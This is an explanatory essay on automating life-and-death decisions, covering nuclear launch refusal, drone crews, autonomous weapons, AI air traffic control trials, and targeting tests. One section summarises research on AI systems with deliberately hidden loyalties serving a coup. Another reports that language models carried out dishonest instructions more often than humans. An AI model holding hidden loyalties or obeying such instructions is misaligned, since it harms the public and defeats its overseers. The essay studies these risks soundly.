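In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to launch nuclear missiles. The course covered the many checks on launch crews, but not the checks on the president. Hering asked an instructor how a crew could know an order was lawful and came from a sane president, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing. According to Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), Hering wrote that he would turn the key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience".

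The Air Force took Hering off the course days before graduation, told him he had no need to know the answer, and retired him after he exhausted his appeals. The head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the missiles, later wrote that Hering would promise to launch only on certain conditions, such as being convinced that it was morally necessary. Hering denied this. He told the board of inquiry that his oath obliged him to carry out only lawful orders, according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011). His case is evidence of how little doubt the Air Force would accept, but he never refused an order to launch.

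The Air Force tries to find reluctant people before they reach a launch centre. In The Kirkwood Call's *They did what* (2011), Steve Jonak, a teacher whom the Air Force had removed from missile school, recalled that trainees watched classified films of what the weapons do and then received a form asking them to promise to launch on a valid presidential order. Wiese writes in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, that the screening programme for people who work with nuclear weapons looks for those who might launch without an order and those "less likely to turn keys when ordered".

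The popular belief that many missile crews would refuse to launch owes much to the 1983 film *WarGames*. In the opening scenes, crews receive what they take to be a real order, and a commander cannot bring himself to launch. The order was a secret test, and Free Press Houston's *War Games* (2007) recounts that 22 percent of the fictional crews failed to fire. The military in the film responds by giving a computer control of the missiles. An online discussion, *ICBM missile crews refusing to launch?*, includes an unsourced story that up to a third of crews refused in a real test in the late 1970s, but a reply suggests that the story may have come from the film.

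Even 22 percent would rarely prevent a launch. Wiese explains that a launch needs "votes" from two crews, and that several crews together can override one that tries to block it. Suppose five crews control the same missiles and each has a 22 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The launch fails only if four or all five refuse:

5 × 0.78 × 0.22⁴ + 0.22⁵ ≈ 0.01

The missiles would therefore be launched 99 times in 100 without any computer in charge. The calculation fails if something about the order makes all the crews doubt it at once, but their doubt would also be most valuable then. If the crews could not launch, an aircraft with its own launch system could launch the missiles by radio.

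*Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 US military instruction that requires each service to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and complete every step in time. The results are classified. The tests behind these estimates use exercise messages, so they probably measure equipment and procedure more than willingness to kill.

Opinion surveys offer some direct evidence of reluctance. UMass Amherst (2025) polled 818 active-duty American troops in June 2025. Among those who first read a scenario in which they were ordered to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 percent said they would obey, according to Asia Times. The figure was 56 percent among those who first answered questions about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. The remaining 31 or 44 percent is a larger share than in the film, but the respondents were not screened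 missile crews and were answering a survey rather than a real order. The researchers had also chosen the act as an example of an illegal order, so a machine that removed this reluctance would mainly make an unlawful attack more likely to be carried out.

### What killing does to drone crews

Drone crews take part in killing without being in danger, so studying them can help show whether machines would spare soldiers psychological harm. Researchers measure at least two kinds of harm. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) involves symptoms such as flashbacks, emotional numbness and constant alertness. Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame about doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs.

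Measured rates of PTSD vary widely. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a research review, cites a large study by Nelson and colleagues in which 8.2 percent of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months. A 2015 survey by Prince and colleagues covered US Air Force intelligence operators, who watch live video of combat but do not fire. In anonymous online answers, 2.5 percent reported symptoms of PTSD, compared with 2 percent of other staff in the same units, though the operators had higher rates of general psychological distress. In a 2011 Air Force survey, 17 percent of drone operators showed signs of clinical distress, a broader category than PTSD.

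Much of the variation may come from differences in the researchers' methods. Counts of new cases over two years are not comparable with counts of symptoms at the time of a survey, and operators may admit more anonymously than to a doctor who can stop them working. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, a study of 41 Israeli drone operators at one base, compared them only with one another, for example by age and combat experience, so it can suggest which operators suffer most but not whether the work harms them more than another military job would. Moral injury is even harder to count because it has no standard diagnosis, although the review reports that crews often suffer it over the ethics of remote killing and the deaths of civilians.

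How much a machine would help depends on which part of the work causes the harm. Software that chose targets might relieve an operator troubled by making that choice. It would do little for an analyst who still had to watch the strike and count the bodies, and Prince's results suggest that watching distresses even people who do not fire. Shorter shifts and more crews could reduce exhaustion without changing who decides. Sparing everyone the sight of an attack would require that nobody watch it, which would leave nobody to notice a mistaken target, such as a school bus.

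### The case for weapons without fear or anger

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the most developed moral argument for autonomous weapons, which is that they could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. Even imperfect weapons would reduce civilian deaths if they made fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers in the same situations.

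Arkin gives several reasons. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching too fast has to weigh the driver's life against his own and those of his comrades. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is certain, even if that means its own destruction. Designers can leave out fear and anger, and can try to avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress notice mainly what fits the story they already believe, as the officers of the *Vincennes* did when they mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter. Software can combine information from many sensors faster than a person. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record and report any abuses it observed.

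Part of the argument rests on US Army surveys. In 2006 the Army's Mental Health Advisory Team anonymously surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. More than a third thought torture acceptable to save a comrade's life, and 17 percent said that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Fewer than half of the Marines said they would report a comrade for harming an innocent civilian. About a tenth of all respondents said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting them or damaging property unnecessarily. Soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so, which supports Arkin's view that emotion contributes to abuse.

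The surveys establish that soldiers fall short, but they don't measure how a machine would perform. Most of the answers describe attitudes, and about nine in ten respondents reported no mistreatment. A fair test would put soldiers and software in the same situations and count wrongful attacks, including those caused by software mistaking a farmer's tool for a rifle, an error that freedom from anger does not prevent.

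Some of the benefits Arkin describes also do not require giving a machine authority. A drone pilot thousands of kilometres away is in no physical danger and can already wait. A robot can record abuses without carrying a weapon. Software can warn an officer that an aircraft is climbing, and an order can require the officer to check that reading before firing. The argument for machine authority is strongest where a remote operator could not respond in time and the software has already proved better than people at telling targets from bystanders.

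Other critics object to the premise that removing emotion makes killing more ethical. Removing emotion would eliminate the fear and anger that cause some atrocities, but also the pity and shame that prevent others. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the rules for fighting justly require respect for the humanity of one's enemies, and that a machine cannot have the relationship with its victims that such respect involves. Someone who accepts this would oppose autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians. Someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths would reply that being killed by a person is no better for the civilian than being killed by a machine.

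Soldiers often commit atrocities because they have orders, or believe they do, rather than because they lose self-control. A calm machine that follows its instructions exactly would not prevent those killings.

### Refusal as a safeguard

In March 1968, American soldiers killed between 347 and 504 unarmed Vietnamese villagers at My Lai, and several later said they had been following orders. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who saw the killing from above, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and told his crew to shoot the Americans if they fired on the group. He arranged for other helicopters to fly the villagers out and reported the killings by radio and to his superiors, who ordered a halt. Most of the soldiers present had not refused to take part, and Thompson intervened too late for most of the victims, but a few people with a conscience and the means to act on it were enough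 to save lives.

The most famous case from the nuclear age is that of Stanislav Petrov. In September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre when its computers reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles and he distrusted the new system. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Petrov could not launch anything himself and disobeyed no order to kill, so his case is about a person doubting a machine. Programmers could have written a rule to question an attack of only five missiles, but only if they had thought of it beforehand.

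Senior officials sometimes provide a safeguard of this kind. During Richard Nixon's last months as president, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. Slate describes this as a response to Nixon's behaviour during the Watergate scandal. The instruction had no firm legal basis. William Perry, who held the same post in the 1990s, told Radiolab that nobody has the right to countermand a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

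Refusal matters most when rulers order troops to fire on their own people. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers who had shot at demonstrators one day mutinied the next, and the Russian monarchy fell within the week. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempted coup collapsed. But this safeguard can fail. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and the army killed at least hundreds of people.

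Rulers have therefore always needed the cooperation of many armed people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could end this dependence, because a leader with enough automated weapons and officials would no longer have to persuade soldiers to cooperate. They describe three dangers: AI systems built to be openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with deliberately hidden loyalties, and a small group having sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. They recommend that military AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that several independent bodies check them for hidden loyalties.

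Part of the concern is that human commanders can each refuse an order, while weapons running the same program will probably all obey or all refuse. Suppose a general orders 100 units to fire on a crowd, and each unit's commander independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is more than 99 percent, and one refusal can encourage others.

That uniformity could also be an advantage. Soldiers carry out most military coups, and people can frighten, bribe or mislead them. A force of machines that reliably refused to fire on civilians might protect a democracy better than its army does, depending on who can change the program. If a president or a defence minister can order an update that removes the refusal, the safeguard is weaker than a reluctant army, because one update does what would otherwise require persuading thousands of soldiers. A proposal for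 weapons that can refuse should specify who must approve a change to those refusals and how someone outside the chain of command could verify it.

Training can make people, too, more likely to refuse. The Kiowa County Press article *Just follow orders or obey the law?* reports that only 9 percent of troops in the UMass poll said they would "obey any order", and that those who had first thought about unlawful orders were less willing to bomb a city.

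### Whether delegation weakens people's own restraint

Even a machine with no authority to refuse takes its instructions from a person, and that person may hold back less from killing when the machine will do it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delegation has this effect on cheating. In one task, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by writing rules for it, choosing the examples it learned from, or setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

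About 95 percent of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could set a goal for the machine instead, fewer than one in five chose full honesty. People cheated more when they could get the machine to misreport without telling it exactly what to do. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that this held whether participants chose to delegate or had to, so the increase cannot have come only from dishonest people choosing to use the machine.

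The researchers also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a large language model. Participants did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to, but the machines were far more likely than the human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding an explicit ban on cheating in that particular task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

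These experiments involved small sums of money and no visible victim, so the percentages cannot be applied to killing. Soldiers also have training, legal duties and comrades watching them. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s came closer to the stakes of war. Volunteers believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks on a researcher's orders, though the machine was a prop. In a standard version, 65 percent continued to the maximum voltage. When volunteers had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate themselves, 30 percent continued to the maximum. When another person worked the switch and the volunteer only did a supporting task, 37 of 40 did.

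Both experiments suggest that people restrain themselves less when they are further from the act, and the one by Köbis and colleagues also suggests that vague instructions weaken restraint. Neither measures how readily a commander would order a machine to kill, because Milgram's intermediary was a person and Köbis and colleagues studied lying. An officer who must name each target has to face what the order means, whereas one who tells software to "suppress resistance" in a district can avoid stating the worst choices. The software may also be less likely than a soldier to ask what the officer meant.

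## Testing whether a machine can control air traffic

The argument from speed needs evidence that a machine's mistakes would do less harm than a person's delay. The most detailed public evidence on controlling a sector comes from Project Bluebird, a research partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The partners tested experimental AI agents, programs that issue instructions to simulated aircraft, on a version of an exam that NATS gives its trainee controllers.

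### A simulated copy of London's airspace

Bluebird's agents work in a digital twin, a simulation matched to a real system using data from that system. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the twin, which reproduces the 32 sectors of the London Area Control Centre, where controllers handle traffic above 19,500 feet. The traffic comes from records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A user picks one or more sectors for an agent to control. Outside those sectors, aircraft retrace their recorded flights. When an aircraft enters a chosen sector, the simulator takes over and the aircraft starts to respond to instructions.

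Two aircraft of the same type rarely climb or descend the same way, because their weight, the wind and the airline's procedures differ. An agent trained on identical flights could learn to depend on a precision that real traffic lacks. The twin therefore draws each aircraft's performance at random from a statistical model of past flights, within physical limits. It also delays the simulated pilots' responses and can make a pilot misinterpret an instruction.

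For descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common aircraft in this airspace, the twin's best single prediction of the descent rate was off by an average of 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard industry model. An error of 566 feet a minute, sustained for one minute, would still use up more than half of the 1,000-foot vertical separation.

In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence needed to show that the digital twin is accurate enough for its intended uses. They do not yet claim to have shown this. The twin simplifies the busy lower airspace around London's airports and mostly leaves out military and police aircraft. Its builders have left radio failures and aircraft straying into controlled airspace for future work, but a safety test would need to include both.

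### The trainees' examination

New NATS trainees spend five months on a basic course that includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. They speak by radio to staff who play the pilots. To adapt the course for machines, Carvell and colleagues held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors. They kept four areas: safety, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, and "controlling", which means giving effective instructions. They left out radio speech and human factors, such as how a trainee recovers from a mistake.

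The machine's version of the test is easier in some respects. The agent sends its instructions through a software interface. It never has to negotiate agreements with neighbouring sectors, because these are fixed in advance, and the testers can switch off the simulated wind.

Agents could practise on the course exercises, but the testers kept the three final ones hidden, as the college does with trainees. Each of these lasted 30 minutes. An instructor watched, graded each area on a four-point scale and wrote down the reasons. A separate assessor then read the reports and rated each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The college has no fixed pass mark. An assessor may overlook a small, isolated error but not a repeated one, and a candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

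Because the grades depend on judgement, instructors might have treated machines differently from people. To check, the team replayed 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents, and showed each one to at least seven instructors. The instructors' agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and they were as consistent when grading machines as when grading people.

The team tested two agents. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers built from interviews with experts. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes and brings them up to cruising altitude. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and altitudes. It tries many variations of the paths and moves towards those that score best on safety and efficiency.

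| Agent and date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Passed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

In January, Hawk failed to get some aircraft to the level agreed with the next sector, and one missed by so much that it affected two other sectors. Its developers changed the rules so that Hawk detected conflicts and moved aircraft into position earlier. In August, every aircraft left the sector at the agreed level. Falcon had passed coordination on its first attempt because its designers required every plan to meet the agreed exit.

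Some of the January failures occurred because one agent was too slow for the examination. Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, described the problem in *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview with CANSO, the trade association for air traffic organisations. The team had to limit how far ahead the agent planned so that it could keep up, and its long-term planning suffered. Faster code or hardware could fix that.

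Hawk has made real progress in seven months, but the basic course is only the first stage of about three years' training. Examiners could also infer less from a machine's pass than from a trainee's. They can assume that a trainee who handles the three exercises would also understand a pilot who reports smoke in the cabin, whereas Hawk has only the rules its developers gave it.

### Failing on safety without a loss of separation

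Both agents failed on safety even though neither let two aircraft come closer than the separation minimum. Falcon's assessor noted several situations in which safety was "not ensured". Hawk's assessor counted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction, after which the agent issued corrective headings.

To meet the standard, an instruction must remain safe even if the controller says nothing more. Suppose an aircraft at 30,000 feet wants to climb to 34,000, and another will cross its path in three minutes at 32,000. If the first aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it will be 2,000 feet above the other when they cross. An agent that relies on this prediction will clear the climb, and the two will usually pass safely. But if the aircraft is heavy and climbs at only 700 feet a minute, it will be just 100 feet above the other when they cross. The agent could notice and intervene,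 provided the radio works and the pilot responds promptly. Trainee controllers learn to clear the aircraft to 31,000 feet first, and to 34,000 only after the other has passed. If the radio fails after the first instruction, the two will still cross 1,000 feet apart.

This standard still matters for a machine that can recheck every aircraft every few seconds, because rechecking doesn't prevent much of what the standard guards against, such as a blocked frequency or a pilot who misses a call. It also matters if the machine fails, because whoever takes over the sector will need time to understand the traffic.

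An agent called Mallard, described in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), applies the standard when it searches for a plan. It simulates the next hour for every aircraft in the sector, with different winds and with pilots who respond slowly. It also simulates a 15-minute communication failure in which each aircraft follows its last instruction. If two aircraft come too close in any of these simulations, Mallard tries a remedy from a list drawn up with experts, then simulates the whole sector again to check for new conflicts. If the remedy has caused one, Mallard deals with that too, or goes back and tries something else. The team has so far tested Mallard only in simplified situations, and it depends on a future airspace layout in which aircraft follow parallel lanes by GPS.

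### Live trials and the controllers' view

NATS has become more modest about the project's purpose. In an early description, it promised the world's first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials. Its later account, *Project Bluebird*, describes agents that could help and "potentially advise" controllers.

The next planned step was a shadow trial, in which an agent receives live data and its decisions are recorded but not carried out. In Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*, Cannon said the project would end in 2026 and aimed to compare agents with human controllers in this way. The magazine Aerospace America also reported plans for a 2026 experiment with real-time data. No results were publicly known by December 2026. Such a trial could show how an agent handles late or missing data, but not the full effects of the agent's decisions,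 because the aircraft follow the human controller's instructions.

The first operational use of the twin's technology was in autumn 2025, when NATS used a platform based on it to test applicants for controller training (NATS, 2026).

*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent published evidence on Hawk and Falcon. Controllers were asked to think aloud while watching the agents work. They found it helpful that the display marked which other aircraft mattered to each decision, but they often judged the control itself to be poor. Hawk treated one aircraft catching up with another at 12 knots as a risk, though the controllers called that speed "basically nothing", and it kept steering a third aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. Falcon showed its complete plans, but the controllers found them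 harder to interpret. These are early findings from ungraded simulations, so they do not show whether the agents had become safer since August 2025.

### Agents that learn

Hawk follows instructions its developers wrote, whereas a program that uses reinforcement learning learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Bluebird's published tests of this method are much simpler than the trainees' examination. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026) tested turns with two aircraft and climbs and descents with only one, in an artificial sector. A case study on a website about AI assurance, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, describes an imaginary trial with live traffic, entered by a learning agent that has passed the examination. The real agent is still in simulation.

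Language models have been better at sounding like controllers than at controlling traffic. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the pilot's side of a recorded light-aircraft flight around San Francisco Bay and had them write the controller's replies. Another model graded a selection of the replies that most resembled the real controller's. These replies averaged about 4.1 out of 5 for brevity and for handling callsigns, but 2.1 for giving the correct instruction. A human expert who regraded some of them scored them about a point higher but also rated correctness lowest.

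The models had no radar picture, live weather or positions of other traffic. A human controller would also struggle to give correct instructions without these, so the low score partly reflects missing information. The nine models did not include the strongest available in December 2026. Still, some of the failures would matter in any system that works through conversation. Under the longest set of rules, models began answering "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction, and each such reply made the next more likely. Providing a complete example of another flight made the replies sound more like a controller's without making them noticeably more correct. This is dangerous because people tend to check a fluent speaker less carefully.

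Training a model on the task itself may work better than giving it instructions. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) trains language models to keep small drones apart, using simulated examples that follow set rules. Controlling simulated drones is still very different from controlling airliners in a London sector.

### A narrower task: ACAS X

ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS II collision avoidance system, has allowed much stronger assurance. Engineers wrote and revised TCAS II's logic largely by hand. For ACAS X, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, working for the FAA, described the problem mathematically and had a computer derive the best response to each situation. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

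The method reduces an encounter between two aircraft to a few numbers: the vertical gap, each aircraft's vertical speed, the seconds until they are close horizontally, and the advisory now on display. For each possible advisory, the model gives the probability of every situation that could follow a second later, allowing for pilots who respond late. The designers also assign costs. A near collision costs a great deal, while an alert, or a reversal from "climb" to "descend", costs a little. The computer starts at the moment when the aircraft are closest and works backwards, one second at a time:

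cost of an advisory now = its immediate cost + the average, over everything that could happen next, of the lowest cost still achievable

Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 5. If staying silent leaves a 2 percent risk of a near collision and an alert cuts that to 0.1 percent, the expected penalty is 20 for silence and 6 for an alert, so the system alerts. If the risk of staying silent is only 0.3 percent, the expected penalty for silence is 3 and the system waits. The computer stores the results in a table, and in flight the system looks up the advisory with the lowest expected penalty, allowing for possible small sensor errors.

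Developers tested the table in flight and in millions of simulated encounters based on radar recordings. Other researchers tried to prove that its advice was safe. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out when each advisory is certain to prevent a collision, provided the pilot responds within stated limits, and checked the proof by computer. They found situations in which a development version of the table gave advice that conflicted with their theorem, so developers could examine those cases before the system entered service. Standards bodies in the United States and Europe published the specification for the airliner version in 2018.

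Even a neural network can be checked this way if its task is small enough. For a drone version of ACAS X, researchers compressed a table of more than two gigabytes into 45 small networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that some of the networks always met certain safety conditions, and found inputs for which others broke them.

A sector controller has far more choices than the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Kent and colleagues count 72 headings, in steps of 5 degrees, and 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet, which gives each aircraft 1,440 combinations. Two aircraft have about 2 million between them, and 19, the most that the FAA's administrator thinks a sector should hold, have about 10⁶⁰. No table could list them, and the designers would also have to assign a numerical value to everything an instructor means by good control. The proofs for ACAS X cover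 only pilots who respond as its model assumes, and European radar recordings show that pilots often do not.

### How many hours would prove it safe

Without a proof, the obvious test is to run the system and count accidents. Suppose accidents happen at random at an average rate of *r* per flight hour. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−rn). The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

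e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

It therefore takes about 300 million flight hours without an accident to show that a system causes no more than one accident per 100 million flight hours. If one accident happens during testing, the requirement rises to about 474 million hours. By the same formula, an examination can prove little, because three half-hour exercises with no loss of separation are consistent with a rate of up to two losses an hour, although the exercises contain more conflicts than ordinary traffic does.

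Eurocontrol's safety requirement ESARR 4 set the tolerable rate of accidents to which air traffic management directly contributes at 1.55 per 100 million flight hours. Demonstrating that rate would take about 194 million flight hours without such an accident. But the target covers the whole system of people, radar, radios and software. If one program were allowed only a tenth of that rate, it would need 1.9 billion hours.

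If each of London's 32 sectors held an average of ten aircraft, day and night, the sectors would together accumulate 2.8 million flight hours a year and take 107 years to reach 300 million. A substantial change to the software would also weaken the evidence from earlier hours, and Hawk's rules changed between January and August 2025.

Driverless cars have got much further with this approach. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Injury crashes happen often enough to make this comparison possible. If human drivers had three per million miles, for example, they would have 810 over 270 million miles and Waymo about 146, a difference far too large to be chance.

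Deaths are much rarer. Even if nobody had died in Waymo's crashes, 270 million miles would only show that the rate was below about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, barely below the American average of roughly 1.2. At an average of 20 miles an hour, those miles represent 13.5 million hours of driving, less than a twentieth of the 300 million hours needed in the air. Waymo could begin with few cars because a mistake by one usually endangers only the people nearby, and a car in difficulty can often stop, unlike an airliner in flight. A collision between two airliners could kill several hundred people.

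### What simulation and near misses can add

Bluebird's digital twin can simulate the whole London area at about ten times real speed, so a thousand copies could produce 300 million flight hours in roughly four days. Developers can use those hours to find errors, compare two versions of an agent on identical traffic, and repeat a rare conflict thousands of times with small changes.

But a clean record would put an upper limit only on the accident rate in the simulation. If the twin leaves out a fault that causes one accident every 10 million hours in real traffic, an agent could complete 300 million simulated hours without an accident and still have ten times the target accident rate. More simulated hours would not reveal the fault, but comparing the twin with live traffic might, if the fault occurred often enough to appear in the data.

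Near misses provide evidence from real operations much sooner than accidents do. If a machine lost separation once every 10,000 flight hours, a million hours would produce about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent. The accident rate is harder to work out from this, because the usual ratio of near misses to collisions comes from traffic under human control, and a machine may fail differently. It might lose separation half as often as people but, when it does, send both aircraft to the same level without detecting the conflict.

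An accident also requires several protections to fail together, and engineers can test each one separately. Suppose the machine leaves two aircraft on a collision course once in 100,000 flight hours, and onboard collision avoidance fails to save them once in 1,000 such cases. Multiplying the two rates gives one collision per 100 million hours. Demonstrating the machine's error rate would take only 300,000 hours without such an error, which a supervised trial could achieve. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and some are not. Controllers' displays and collision avoidance systems both use the height that an aircraft's transponder reports, so a single wrong reading could cause both to fail.

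## Testing whether a machine can choose targets

Air traffic testers can recognise a mistake by checking whether two aircraft came too close. People who test targeting software often can't judge an attack from a recording alone, because whether it was wrong depends on who was at the target and what the attacker could have found out beforehand. They must also allow for an enemy who is trying to make the software fail.

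A military that wants a machine to choose targets has to show that the machine identifies people and objects correctly, that its attacks comply with the law of war, and that both remain true when an enemy tries to deceive it.

### What the law requires of an attacker

The main rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. An attacker who doubts whether a person, or a building such as a school, is a lawful target must presume that they are civilian. Software that names objects does only part of this, because it might recognise a pickup truck every time without detecting whether fighters or farmers are using it. A soldier who surrenders stops being a lawful target at once, though an infrared camera may show the same warm shape as before.

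Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. The law sets no fixed ratio between the two. Destroying a rocket launcher next to an occupied house may be lawful if the launcher is about to fire on a town, and unlawful if it has run out of rockets. Programmers could set a limit, such as no attack that the software estimates would kill more than two civilians, and testers could check that the software stays within it. But whoever set that limit would have made the legal judgement, perhaps months earlier and without knowing about the house.

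Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify a target, choosing weapons and timing that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for these checks cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping them. A test of precaution needs many cases in which the right response is not to fire, because a system that shoots at everything would get a perfect score on a test range containing only enemy tanks.

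### Legal review and operational testing

Article 36 of the Protocol requires each member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They also ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

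A rifle passes legal review easily because the soldier holding it distinguishes military targets from civilians. In an autonomous weapon the software does this, so the lawyers need to know how often it is wrong in the places where the armed forces intend to use the weapon. Article 36 does not specify how to measure this. It sets no minimum amount of testing, assigns no outside body to check the results, and does not require governments to publish them. It also does not specify how much an update can change the software before the weapon counts as new. Lawyers disagree about whether the article covers a program that only recommends targets, although such a program can influence thousands of attacks.

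Operational testing supplies some of the missing evidence. Earlier trials mostly establish whether a weapon meets its specification. In an operational test, ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions against people playing the enemy. In the United States, a Pentagon office independent of the weapon's developers oversees these tests for major programmes. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office to cut about half its staff.

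Testing a system on ten kinds of vehicle, five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three viewing angles means covering 600 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1 percent in one combination takes about 300 trials without a mistake, by the formula for clean records in air traffic (r ≈ 3/n), and showing it in all of them takes about 180,000. Testers cannot stage that many trials with real vehicles, so they turn to simulation, which Human Rights Watch says can assess AI systems only partially. Americans for Responsible Innovation says nobody can reliably predict how trained software will behave in conditions unlike its training. One response is to limit the system to conditions the testers have covered, such as open desert in daylight.

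### An enemy who tries to deceive the system

Ordinary trials measure how often the system fails by chance, but an enemy will search for the cases in which it fails and repeat them. In 2017 MIT students 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that made an image classifier label it a rifle from almost every angle. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a trial in which a robot that had been learning to detect people failed to detect any of the eight US Marines who tried to reach it. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree.

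A human guard would probably have noticed a box crossing a field. People fall for other tricks, as NATO pilots did when they bombed dummy tanks in Kosovo in 1999. But a pilot who learns of a trick can warn the rest of the squadron the same day, while developers may have to retrain and retest their software, and every copy has the same weakness until they do.

An enemy may also want the weapon to fire at the wrong thing. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries could deliberately cause friendly fire or civilian deaths so that allies close their bases and airspace to American forces. Directive 3000.09 already requires weapons to withstand manipulation by an adversary, but Gallego was concerned that the White House had given the Pentagon only 90 days to update the directive and might shorten testing. In a demanding test, testers would tell a team of attackers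 how the system works, let them try to fool it, and measure how long they need.

### Why a 99 percent accurate system can be wrong half the time

Even when no enemy is trying to deceive the system, its accuracy alone is a poor guide to how many of its chosen targets are hostile. Suppose a radar is following 1,000 objects, or tracks, of which 10 are hostile, and a classifier is right 99 percent of the time about both hostile and non-hostile tracks. It flags nearly all of the 10 hostile tracks, but it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 990, or about 10, so half of the tracks it flags are not hostile.

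The result depends on how common hostile tracks are, which statisticians call the base rate:

| Hostile tracks in 1,000 | Hostile tracks flagged | Innocent tracks flagged | Share of flagged tracks that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 99% |
| 900 | 891 | 1 | 99.9% |

When 900 of the 1,000 tracks are hostile, the classifier almost never flags an innocent one, but it misses 9 attackers. A warship facing a salvo of missiles may encounter this mix, and its crew might reasonably let the software fire. The same software, with the same accuracy, would be far more dangerous beneath a busy airway. A test report therefore needs to include the mix of traffic used in the test.

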